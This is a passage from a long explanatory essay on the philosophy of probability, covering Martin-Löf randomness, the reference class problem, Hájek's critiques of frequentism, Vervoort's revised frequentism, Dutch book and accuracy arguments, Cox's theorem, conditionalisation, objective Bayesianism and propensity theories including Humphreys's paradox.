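In 1966, the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined random sequences in a way that excludes Ville's sequences. He replaced place selections with a much wider class of statistical tests. A test is an algorithm that lists, for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, a set of suspicious beginnings, such that a fair coin has a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ of producing at least one of them. A sequence fails the test if it has a suspicious beginning for every k. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test.

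One test rejects beginnings in which the 1s never take the lead. The probability of such a beginning is 252/1024, or about 0.25, for ten tosses of a fair coin and about 0.0008 for a million, and it keeps shrinking towards 0. The test can therefore meet the limit at every level by using longer and longer beginnings, and Ville's sequence fails at every level. Sequences that pass every test obey the law of the iterated logarithm and have the right frequencies under all of Church's place selections.

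The repair succeeds as a definition of randomness but doesn't give frequentists a definition of probability. Each test relies on the probabilities of a sequence's finite initial segments, so one must define a fair coin before asking whether a sequence is random for it. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) tries to build probability theory on Martin-Löf's definition, and criticizes earlier research for mostly studying notions of randomness for their own sake. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) raises another difficulty. Some sequences are random relative to an interval of probabilities, but not relative to any narrower interval that an algorithm can compute. It is harder to guarantee that frequencies converge for these sequences, so even a good definition of randomness may not supply the single number that von Mises wanted.

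### Reference classes and single cases

Suppose a woman wants to know the probability that she will live to 80. She is also a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share of people who reach 80 differs between these three groups. Frequentism assigns a probability to each group but not to her as an individual, which is known as the reference class problem. Narrowing the group until it matches her in every respect leaves only her, and the frequency is then 0 or 1.

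Von Mises accepted this consequence and thought the phrase "probability of death" had no meaning when applied to one person, however much a doctor knew about that person's health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that, since his collectives are infinite, the phrase should be equally meaningless for a million people, or any other finite number. Many events also seem impossible to repeat, such as a particular presidential election or an event in the very early universe, yet it seems natural to give them probabilities between 0 and 1. Karl Popper came to prefer propensities, the tendencies of a physical set-up, partly to allow for such cases.

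The reference class problem also arises outside frequentism. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, compares it to a difficulty for theories of evidential support, which must account for all the relevant evidence. It is unclear which evidence is relevant to a person's lifespan unless we already have some probabilities. The problem therefore doesn't by itself favour another interpretation, but counting alone doesn't determine which frequency to use.

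### Hájek's case against hypothetical frequencies

The philosopher Alan Hájek has given fifteen arguments against finite frequentism and another fifteen against the infinite version. Steeger, in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, presents them as a dilemma. If probabilities are finite frequencies, they lack the full range of values that the mathematics allows. If they are limits of frequencies in infinite series, nobody will ever observe those series. Hájek's slogan for the finite version is "good methodology, bad analysis", meaning that counting is a good way to estimate a probability but does not define what a probability is.

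In *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009), Hájek criticizes the infinite version, which defines the probability of heads as the limiting frequency that a coin would have if someone tossed it forever. One of his complaints, which the encyclopedia entry repeats, is that this has "left empiricism behind". Frequentism appealed to people who wanted probability to rest on observed facts, but no one has observed an endless series of tosses. The coin would have to survive infinitely many tosses, which may break the laws of nature, and there may be no fact about how such a series would go.

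Any finite run of tosses is logically compatible with any limiting frequency. A coin could land heads on its first billion tosses and still have a limiting frequency of heads of 1/10. Sober's example of a fair coin that lands heads forever raises a further problem. The limiting frequency of heads would be 1 and the probability 1/2, even though the limit is supposed to define the probability.

Hájek illustrates the dependence on order with a coin tossed on a train that shunts back and forth along an east-west track. In time order, the results are heads, heads, tails, repeated forever, so the frequency of heads is 2/3. From west to east, heads and tails alternate, so the frequency is 1/2. Hájek asks why one order should have priority over the other.

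Von Mises answered complaints about infinity by arguing that every science idealises, and that the gap between a limit and an observed frequency is like the gap between an ideal prediction and a real measurement. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), de Finetti rejected the comparison because a physical theory that captured every relevant detail could in principle predict a measurement exactly, whereas probability theory allows large deviations even when its assumptions hold perfectly. His reply seems right about coins, since a fair coin can land heads 60 times in 100 without departing from the theory. *Reviving Frequentism* accepts that this imprecision is intrinsic and tries to explain it through typicality, the idea that a physical theory gives almost all possible initial conditions the same long-run frequencies.

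Steeger responds to Hájek by treating limiting frequencies as approximations, meaning inexact descriptions of long finite series, so nobody has to suppose that an infinite series exists. This avoids the problem that a coin would wear out before it could be tossed infinitely many times, but it leaves open how close the approximation has to be.

### Vervoort's revision

*A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, September 2026) answered that question with a revised frequentism that builds the degree of precision into the definition of probability. An outcome has a stable frequency to precision δ if someone can repeat the experiment under the same conditions, enough times for that precision, and the frequencies of all the possible outcomes settle within δ of constant values. The outcome's probability to precision δ is then its frequency in such a series once the number of trials is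 large enough, and outcomes whose frequencies don't settle have no probability.

Most of the theory concerns the conditions. In *A detailed interpretation of probability, and its link with quantum mechanics* (2010), Vervoort had already argued that a random experiment has several parts. In a die throw, these are the die, the hand that throws it and the table it lands on. Glue on the table can change the probabilities as much as loading the die can. For natural events such as radioactive decay, the environment takes the place of the hand and the table.

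A stable frequency can be hard to achieve. Physicists have made oil droplets "walk" across a vibrating film of oil, and measured the probability that a droplet passes through a given region. They can do this only within narrow ranges of droplet size, viscosity and vibration. Outside them, the movement becomes erratic or the film absorbs the droplet. Vervoort thinks the number of cars parked in a street may never have stable frequencies, because a new shop can open while someone is still counting. Weather frequencies drift with the climate, but may be stable enough to give rough probabilities.

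This deals with several of the earlier problems. Vervoort doesn't need collectives or place selections, so Ville's theorem doesn't apply. In the alternating-blocks example, the frequency of "A and B" eventually stays between about 1/6 and 1/3, so "A and B" has probability 1/4 to a precision of 0.1 but no probability to a precision of 0.01. In the train example, the relevant order is the one in which the experiment produces its results. Vervoort adds that the coin's perfect regularity must have a cause. If the coin lands heads whenever the train moves forward, an experimenter who records the direction can get a probability of 1 for heads given forward motion.

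The same approach explains Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. Choosing the two ends by spinning a pointer twice gives 1/3, choosing the midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing the midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. These are three different experiments, and the puzzle doesn't specify which one to perform.

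Vervoort "emphatically" disagrees that frequentism leaves empiricism behind. Countless experiments have shown frequencies settling as trials accumulate, which is as much confirmation as any scientific hypothesis can have. Physics also routinely uses claims about what would happen. Textbooks define an electric field by the force a small charge would experience if placed there, and nobody concludes for that reason that electromagnetism isn't empirical.

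This is a good answer to the complaint about infinity, since repeating an experiment ten thousand times is physically possible. But it still relies in part on what would happen. Vervoort holds that an outcome can have a probability even if nobody ever performs the experiment, provided that it is possible to do so, and the probability of heads for an untossed coin then depends on tosses that never happen. Vervoort also leaves open what makes frequencies settle, whereas a defender of the electric field can say what produces the force.

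The phrase "large enough" is a bigger difficulty. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads has a nearly 5 percent probability of differing from 1/2 by at least 0.01. In a million tosses, such a difference is extremely improbable but still possible. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) argues that any frequency definition for finitely many trials is circular in the same way as one based on the weak law of large numbers, and that some version of Cournot's principle is needed to avoid the circularity. Vervoort would treat an unexpected frequency as a reason to look for a change in the conditions. That is sensible for an experimenter, but deciding when a frequency is unexpected requires a judgement about probability.

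The fit with Kolmogorov's axioms also becomes approximate. Shares within one series add exactly, but if three experimenters each measure one of three exclusive outcomes in a separate series, to a precision of 0.01, their results may sum to anything from 0.97 to 1.03. Vervoort recovers exact values by letting δ shrink to 0 as the number of trials goes to infinity, which brings back von Mises's limits. Countable additivity doesn't follow from those limits, so Vervoort has to take it from Kolmogorov's calculus, along with the rest of the mathematics.

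Vervoort answers the reference class problem by tying every probability to a specified experiment. Someone at a bus stop who knows only that one bus comes every hour may put the probability of a bus in the next five minutes at 5/60, while someone watching from a tower may put it close to 1. Vervoort considers these different experiments because the two people observe by different means. Both numbers are therefore objective, but the woman who wants to know whether she will reach 80 still doesn't know which experiment to count herself in. Vervoort agrees with von Mises that events nobody can repeat, such as a particular dictator starting a world war, have no probability in the scientific sense. People may still have a "subjective likelihood" in mind, and may have to act on it.

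## Probability as degree of belief

A woman can be more or less confident that she will live to 80, even if no frequency settles whether she will. On the subjective interpretation, her degree of confidence is a probability. P stands for one person's credences, so two people can give the same event different probabilities, and an unrepeatable event has a probability as long as someone has an opinion about it.

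Frequencies satisfy the finite axioms because counts add up, but people's beliefs can violate them. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought a woman described to them was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The axioms rule this out because P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the degree-of-belief interpretation isn't admissible if just anyone's credences count as probabilities.

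Subjectivists therefore consider only the credences of rational people. This makes the axioms a norm that people can break but ought not to, so subjectivists need to argue for them. The best-known arguments are based on bets, accuracy and consistent reasoning.

### The Dutch book argument

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently connected credences with bets in the 1920s and 1930s. De Finetti defined a person's credence in an event as the price at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it, divided by the prize. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow considers $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't.

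Suppose this person also has a credence of 0.6 that it won't rain. They will pay $0.60 for a ticket on rain and $0.60 for a ticket on no rain, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so they lose $0.20 whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from them for $0.80 and collect $1. The person avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two credences sum to 1.

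The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe of this kind for each axiom. Someone with a negative credence would pay another person to take a ticket, and might also owe them $1 on it. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in an event that is certain to happen would sell a ticket for $0.90 and then have to pay out $1.

Suppose someone violates additivity by having credences of 0.2 in A, 0.3 in B and only 0.4 in "A or B", where A and B are mutually exclusive. They buy tickets on A and on B for $0.50 in total and sell a ticket on "A or B" for $0.40. If A or B occurs, they receive $1 and owe it to the buyer. If neither occurs, no ticket pays. They lose $0.10 in every case. If their credence in "A or B" were above 0.5, the bookmaker would reverse the bets.

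The argument would prove little if people who obeyed the axioms could also be made to lose for certain. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if a person's prices satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Each ticket's price equals its average payoff, calculated with the person's own probabilities, so the average net gain from any finite set of these bets is 0. If every outcome were a loss, the average would be negative.

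### Is a sure loss irrational?

A person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. They could even profit if someone offered to buy both tickets from them for $0.60 each, since they would collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book and notes that it seems to support a parallel argument for breaking the axioms.

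Hájek's solution is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A person with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell the two tickets for $0.60 each. They can make the same sure gain, but nobody can get them to accept a sure loss.

Ramsey's remarks suggest that a Dutch book matters mainly because it exposes an inconsistency in a person's valuations, which is there even if the person never bets. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the axioms would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". In the additivity example, a ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay the same as a single ticket on "A or B", yet the person values that payoff at $0.50 in one form and $0.40 in the other.

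This reply depends on the assumption that the price of two bets is the sum of their separate prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance to buy a newspaper, but refuse to make both because he could then have to walk home. He refuses because he needs his last $2 more than the first, not because anything is wrong with his beliefs.

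The standard remedy is to state the prizes in units of utility, a measure of how much a person values each outcome. Ramsey worked out how to measure utility and credence together, using only a person's preferences. He started with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. If they prefer one prize to another but don't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails, their credence in heads is 1/2. Their preferences among gambles on the coin then give a scale of utility, which can be used to measure their other credences. If they are indifferent between a guaranteed outcome with utility 6 and a gamble that yields utility 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, their credence in rain is 6/10.

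Ramsey proved that credences measured in this way satisfy the finite axioms if the person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions. But one can also represent the same preferences with numbers that break the axioms, by changing the rule for combining credences with utilities. Treating the probabilities as the person's real credences therefore requires a further reason.

David Christensen tried to separate the Dutch book argument from preferences by imagining simple agents who care only about money and value every dollar equally. If their credences break the axioms, they consider a set of bets fair even though it is sure to lose them money. Christensen concluded that the credences themselves are defective, and so would be defective in anyone. The encyclopedia entry objects that the example shows only that the credences and preferences are defective in combination. But it accepts that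 the Dutch book reveals a defect in how a person evaluates options, given idealised assumptions about how credences and evaluations are connected.

The argument is therefore persuasive when credences are treated as a guide to action. The philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara object that it does not apply to credences as a representation of the world, because whether someone is bound to lose money has nothing to do with whether their beliefs are true.

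### The accuracy argument

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) answered this objection by appealing to accuracy instead of money. He treats a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get is either right or wrong, but an estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number. An estimate of 3.27 hits can be sensible even though nobody can get 3.27 hits, and a credence of 0.6 can be sensible even though no truth value is 0.6.

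A common way to score such estimates is to add the squares of their errors, so lower scores are better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score of this kind for weather forecasts in 1950. If it rains, the person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has errors of 0.4 and 0.6, and a score of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the errors swap and the score is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so the person can be certain that switching to them would improve accuracy without learning anything about the weather.

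The same thing happens whenever credences in A and not-A, say p and q, fail to sum to 1. Let the excess p + q − 1 be 2d, and subtract d from each credence, leaving r in A and 1 − r in not-A. If A is true, the original errors were 1 − r − d and 1 − r + d, and the score was

(1 − r − d)² + (1 − r + d)² = 2(1 − r)² + 2d².

The new score is 2(1 − r)², which is lower by 2d². If A is false, the score falls from 2r² + 2d² to 2r², again by 2d². In the rain example, d is 0.1, so the score improves by 0.02.

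De Finetti had proved the general result for any finite number of propositions. Plotted as points in space, the sets of credences that satisfy the axioms form a region without dents or holes. Each corner of the region is a consistent way of assigning truth and falsity to the propositions. Moving from a point outside the region to the nearest point in it shortens the distance to every corner, including the one that represents the truth.

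De Finetti used the score to set penalties in a game played for money, so he was free to choose the rule, but Joyce needed a rule that measures inaccuracy. He proposed conditions that any reasonable measure should meet, and proved that under every such measure, credences that break the axioms are less accurate than some alternative that obeys them, however the world turns out. Maher, in *Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, replies that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them.

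The philosopher John Norton makes a broader objection in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*. If one raises the errors to the power 2.01 or 1.99 instead of 2, the proof no longer works. The effect is easier to see with a larger change. Suppose a person has a credence of 1/3 in each of three runners winning a race that exactly one of them will win. Whoever wins, these are the scores for this person and for two rivals whose credences break the axioms:

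| Credence in each runner | Squared errors | Cubed errors | Absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.370 | 1.333 |
| 0.4 | 0.680 | 0.344 | 1.400 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, the best credence in each runner winning is 1/3. With cubed error it is 0.4, so the three credences add up to 1.2. With absolute error, perhaps the most natural measure, it is 0, although one of the runners has to win.

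Defenders usually respond by requiring scoring rules to be strictly proper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes as now the most common assumption in such arguments. Under a strictly proper rule, anyone whose credences are probabilities expects their own credences to score better than any others. Squared errors have this property, but cubed and absolute errors don't. The restriction has some appeal because, if the three runners are evenly matched, 1/3 each seems a reasonable opinion, and it would be odd if switching to another opinion before the race improved one's expected score.

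Norton considers this circular, because strictly proper rules were designed for people whose credences are already probabilities. Under the squared-error rule, people whose credences are not probabilities can expect a better score if they misreport them. For example, if someone has a credence of 0.6 in each of two possible outcomes and weights the scores by those credences, reporting 0.5 for each gives the best expected score.

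The charge is only partly right. The proof starts from the claim that probabilities are sometimes reasonable credences and derives the stronger claim that nothing else ever is. But someone who doubts the axioms could ask why the proof doesn't also assume that credences summing to 1.2 are sometimes reasonable. Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis and Replies to Briggs, Joyce, and Kotzen*, refers to laws of rationality that credences must satisfy. The accuracy argument supports such a law only for people who already accept a credence of 1/3 in each of three possibilities, but nearly everyone does.

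### Cox's theorem

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox took an approach that used neither bets nor scores. He supposed that a person assigns each proposition a number for how plausible it is given some information, and asked how the numbers for "not a" and "a and b" must depend on simpler ones. Beck (2018), in *Contrasting Implications of the Frequentist and Bayesian Interpretations of Probability*, explains that Cox assumed only that fixed but unspecified functions relate these numbers. The plausibility of "not a" depends only on that of a. The plausibility of "a and b" given c depends only on the plausibility of b given c and of a given both b and c. One first judges b, then judges a supposing b is true.

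Call the second function F, and consider "a and b and c" given some background information. Let z be the plausibility of c, y that of b given c, and x that of a given both b and c. One can combine a with b first, or b with c first. The two routes lead to the same proposition, so they must give the same plausibility:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

This is Cox's functional equation. If F is smooth and increases with each of its inputs, every solution is ordinary multiplication on some scale. There is a function w for which

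w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

For instance, people might rate an event by how surprising it would be, with a rating of x meaning "as surprising as x heads in a row from a fair coin". If b has a rating of 3 and a has a rating of 2 given b, "a and b" has a rating of 5. Here F is addition, which satisfies the equation. Replacing each rating x with (1/2)ˣ turns the sum into a product, 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. (Higher ratings mean lower plausibility here, but the reasoning is the same.)

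The assumption about "not a" fixes the rest of the scale. Negating a proposition twice restores the original, and negation must also fit with the product rule. It follows that for some positive power m, the values wᵐ for a and not-a always sum to 1. Setting P = wᵐ leaves the product rule intact and gives

P(a and b | c) = P(a | b and c) × P(b | c) and P(not a | c) = 1 − P(a | c).

The sum rule follows because "a or b" is true unless both a and b are false. Applying the two rules to that negation gives P(a or b | c) = P(a | c) + P(b | c) − P(a and b | c). If a and b can't both be true, the last term is 0, giving finite additivity. As Beck notes, Kolmogorov's axioms for a finite set of outcomes are then a special case, except that conditional probability is the starting point and the ratio formula follows from the product rule.

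Because it allows rescaling, Cox's theorem has a weaker conclusion than the Dutch book argument. Someone who always reports the square of a probability would give heads and tails 0.25 each for a fair coin. This is consistent with Cox's theorem, because the numbers are still probabilities on an unusual scale. But if this person used them as prices for tickets that pay $1, they would sell one ticket on heads and one on tails for a total of $0.50, then have to pay out $1.

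In 1999, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a more serious gap. He constructed plausibilities for a finite set of outcomes that meet Cox's stated assumptions but that no rescaling can turn into probabilities. Cox's proof works only if the functional equation holds for all values of x, y and z, or at least for values packed closely together. A finite set of outcomes has only finitely many propositions, so the equation has to hold only for the few combinations that occur.

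The usual repair is to assume richness, meaning that propositions exist with plausibilities as close as one likes to any chosen x, y and z. One defence is that a person could always consider further events, such as where a spinning pointer will stop. But someone thinking about a single throw of a die may never have considered a pointer, and the theorem then applies only to how they would reason if they did. Cox also assumed that a single number can represent plausibility, which advocates of imprecise credences deny.

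The propositions must also obey ordinary logic. *A discussion on the origin of quantum probabilities* (Holik, Plastino and Sáenz, 2018) derives different rules by applying Cox's method to a different logic of events.

### Learning from evidence

All three arguments concern a person's credences at one time, as do the axioms. The ratio formula relates P(A | E) to credences that the person already has, and leaves open what they should think after learning that E is true. Bayesians usually add a second norm, conditionalisation:

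P_new(A) = P_old(A | E),

where E is everything the person has learned. In the example of the bartender's coin, which lands on an unknown favoured side 70 percent of the time, a first flip of heads should raise the credence that the second will be heads from 0.5 to 0.58. Someone who stayed at 0.5 or jumped to 0.9 would break this norm but could satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms both before and after the flip. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that no set of bets based on the new credences alone could guarantee such a person a loss.

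The philosopher David Lewis found a way to guarantee a loss with bets at two times. Suppose a bettor currently has the right conditional credence, 0.58, but plans to stay at 0.5 if the first flip lands heads. Before that flip, a bookmaker sells the bettor three tickets, each at a price the bettor considers fair. If the flip lands heads, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket for $0.50, a price the bettor then also considers fair.

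| Ticket | Price paid | Received if first flip is heads | Received if first flip is tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if both flips are heads | $0.29 | $0.50 | $0 |
| $0.58 if the first flip is tails | $0.29 | $0 | $0.58 |
| $0.08 if the first flip is heads | $0.04 | $0.08 | $0 |
| Total | $0.62 | $0.58 | $0.58 |

They lose $0.04 either way. The bookmaker exploits the gap between the 0.58 they accept now and the 0.5 they plan to accept later.

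Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this works only if the person has a definite plan that the bookmaker can exploit. The bookmaker cannot exploit someone who makes no plan and simply ends up at 0.5 after the flip. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) therefore states the norm as a requirement to *plan* to conditionalise, and treats it separately from the requirement to obey the axioms. The possible pieces of evidence must also be mutually exclusive. J. Dmitri Gallow has shown that if they overlap, a bookmaker can exploit people who do conditionalise.

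Sensible people can also face a sure loss on bets made at different times. Christensen imagines someone who has just taken a drug that will make them believe, an hour from now, that they can fly. They should not trust that future belief, yet a bookmaker could use the predictable change in their credences to guarantee them a loss. A sure loss over time is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss on bets made all at once.

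Conditionalisation also assumes that people become certain of their evidence. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for cases where they don't. If someone glimpses the first flip in poor light and becomes 80 percent confident that it landed heads, their credence in heads on the second flip becomes 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.548. This is the law of total probability, with the old conditional credences weighted by the new credences about the first flip. As with conditionalisation, keeping the old conditional credences is an assumption that doesn't follow from the axioms.

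### Subjective and objective Bayesians

These norms still allow almost any starting point. One person may begin by thinking that the coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, while another is 99 percent sure that it favours heads. Subjective Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition consider both rational, provided that their credences are coherent and they conditionalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view would allow people to be certain of absurdities.

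Ramsey wanted credences to be reasonable as well as consistent, and judged them by the habits that produce them. If someone tends to expect yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, their best credence that a given one is unwholesome is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Other subjectivists require credences to match known chances.

Objective Bayesians go further and hold that people with the same information should have the same credences. Their oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named and criticised. The principle assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one over another. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, each door has a probability of 1/3.

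The principle can give conflicting answers when there is more than one way to divide up the alternatives. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and nothing else is known about their sizes. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot, out of a possible 1, so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. It also has a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, out of a possible 1, so treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8. The three descriptions refer to the same event, and a probability function can give an event only one value.

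The puzzle is mainly a problem for people who want to derive the answer from ignorance alone. A frequentist can measure the cubes from the production line, and a subjective Bayesian can accept any of the three answers as someone's degree of belief.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes, the best-known objective Bayesian, tried to answer this objection with an invariance condition, under which two problems in which we have the same knowledge should get the same probabilities. For cubes with sides between 1/4 foot and 1 foot, we can satisfy this condition by spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the length. Lengths from 1/4 to 1/2 foot then get the same probability as lengths from 1/2 to 1 foot. Using areas or volumes instead only multiplies the logarithms by 2 or 3, so each range has probability 1/2 in all three cases.

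This solution fails for the original factory, which has no minimum size. The ranges from 1/8 to 1/4, from 1/16 to 1/8, and so on forever would all need the same probability, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities can't sum to 1.

Jaynes also promoted the principle of maximum entropy, which extends indifference to cases where we know something. For probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is

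−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread. The principle of maximum entropy recommends choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy among all those that fit what is known. If we know nothing else about a spinner marked 1, 2 and 3, that means 1/3 for each number. If we know only that its average result is 2.5, it means about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 also give this average, but they would rule out a 1 without any evidence against it.

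Maximum entropy still depends on which alternatives one starts with, and in physics, indifference gives different answers for different particles. Two distinguishable particles can occupy two states in four ways. If these arrangements are equally likely, the probability of finding both particles in the same state is 1/2. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are only three equally likely arrangements, and the probability is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is 0. The second count applies to photons and the third to electrons, which physicists could not have learned from indifference alone.

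Baez (2003), in *Bayesian Probability Theory and Quantum Mechanics*, doubts that the two camps are seriously in conflict. He considers the choice of starting probabilities subjective, but thinks there are good rules to guide it in some situations. If a coin looks symmetrical, one can reasonably start with 1/2, while accepting that someone may have secretly weighted it. This is a sensible description of practice, though an objective Bayesian would add that ignoring the symmetry without a reason is a mistake, not just a matter of taste.

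### Probability in the mind

Jaynes held that probabilities express incomplete information, and that treating them as properties of objects is a "mind projection fallacy". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised this view in the essay *Probability is in the Mind*. He imagines a coin-flipping machine that gets heads half the time, and a robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics that can predict each flip with 90 percent accuracy. Yudkowsky argues that the figures of 50 and 90 percent reflect the different information available to a human observer and the robot, and that neither is the "real probability" of a given flip.

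A puzzle about a hand of cards makes a similar point. Someone draws two cards from a pack that contains only the ace and two of hearts and the ace and two of spades. There are six possible hands. If they say they have at least one ace, five hands remain and one of these has both aces, so the probability of two aces is 1/5. If they say they have the ace of spades, three hands remain and the probability is 1/3. This seems strange, because anyone with an ace must have one ace or the other, and learning which one would give 1/3 in either case. Yudkowsky argues that the two statements rule out different hands, and that the puzzle arises only if one thinks of the probability as a property of the cards.

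These examples show that credences should depend on information, but they don't refute frequentism. Over many deals, about one in five hands with at least one ace has two aces, and about one in three hands with the ace of spades has two. The robot's 90 percent is also a frequency, the share of flips it predicts correctly. Vervoort would treat the robot and the human as performing different experiments, as he does with the people at the bus stop and in the tower.

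One reader of the essay, drawing on Jaynes, pictured every possible way of launching the coin as a point, coloured black if it leads to heads and white if it leads to tails. The two colours are so finely mixed that an ordinary observer can only narrow the launch down to a grey patch, and the shade of grey is the probability of heads. The size of the patch depends on the observer's information, while the mixing of the colours depends on the coin and the laws of motion. Another reader objected that probability based on ignorance doesn't rule out a different kind that belongs to the world, particularly if quantum events are indeterministic and no robot could predict them.

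## Chances of single events and how they guide belief

A radium atom has a probability of about 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. If quantum events are indeterministic, this number doesn't measure anyone's ignorance. It also seems to apply to each atom, not only to a large sample. In 1957, Karl Popper proposed his propensity theory to make sense of such single-case probabilities in quantum mechanics. The theory treats them as tendencies of a physical set-up.

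### Propensities

Charles Peirce had suggested a similar idea in 1910. He wrote that a die has a "would-be", much as a person has habits, and that its probability of landing on 3 or 6 describes this would-be. Peirce thought of the would-be as a property of the die, whereas Popper's propensities belong to the whole arrangement for throwing it.

Popper's original theory still depended on frequencies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it gave a fair die an extremely strong tendency to land on 3 in one sixth of an endless series of throws, so 1/6 was the frequency, not the strength of the tendency. Critics complained that this was hardly different from von Mises's frequentism. Ronald Giere in 1973, and Popper himself by 1990, let propensities apply to single trials. On a single-case theory, the die has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on 3 on its next throw. A coin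 tossed only once can then have a probability of 1/2 without anyone having to decide which series the toss belongs to.

It is hard to say what such a tendency is, though. Critics compare the theory to the explanation, given by a doctor in Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Giere likened propensities to physical quantities such as electric charge, but Christopher Hitchcock considers the comparison misleading. Physicists discovered by experiment that charge comes in two kinds and that like charges repel, but no obvious experiment could reveal whether propensities are non-negative or whether they add. A propensity theorist can stipulate that they satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, but that doesn't show that anything in the world satisfies them.

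### Humphreys's paradox

In 1985, Humphreys argued that propensities actually break the rules of probability. His example, with numbers added here, involves a photon on its way to a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. At the outset, the photon has a propensity of 0.8 to reach the mirror. If it does, it has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through, and it cannot pass through without reaching the mirror. By the law of total probability and Bayes's theorem,

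P(passes) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

P(reaches | passes) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 1.

But if a propensity is a physical tendency, events at the mirror come too late to affect whether the photon gets there. Its propensity to reach the mirror, given that it later passes through, should still be 0.8. The two values are incompatible. The probability that the photon reaches the mirror and passes through is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if we start with its probability of reaching the mirror, but 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if we start with its probability of passing through.

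Some philosophers would choose a different value for the backward propensity. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, explains that if conditional propensities measure causal influence, the value should be 0, since later events don't influence earlier ones. Others hold that the value must be 0 or 1, because by then the earlier event has either happened or not. For the photon, a value of 1 would agree with Bayes's theorem, but this agreement is particular to that example. Suppose one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, 1 percent of them defective, and another makes 200, 2 percent of them defective. Eight of the twelve defective frisbees come from the first machine, so Bayes's theorem gives a probability of 2/3, rather than 0 or 1, that a defective frisbee came from it.

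David Miller and Christopher McCurdy reply that all these propensities belong to the set-up at the start. The propensity to reach the mirror given passing through is the set-up's tendency to produce both events, divided by its tendency to produce passing through. Out of 1,000 photons, about 800 will reach the mirror and 400 will pass through, and all of those 400 will have reached the mirror. The value is therefore 1, and no influence has to run backwards in time. *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* similarly gives each set-up its own probability function with the usual ratio formula.

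Humphreys objects that this keeps the mathematics but loses what was distinctive about conditional propensities, since a ratio of two tendencies of the set-up isn't itself a tendency and doesn't express a physical relation between the two events. He also describes a radioactive source inside an imperfect detector. The emission of a particle is irreducibly random, so in his view its propensity is the same whether or not the detector later registers the particle.

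Humphreys may be right that the ratio is a poor measure of influence. But every particle the detector registers was emitted, so anyone who wants to predict or count results needs the value 1. Kolmogorov's three axioms don't mention conditional probability, and the unconditional propensities in the photon example satisfy them. The dispute is about whether the ratio formula correctly defines "the propensity of A given B".

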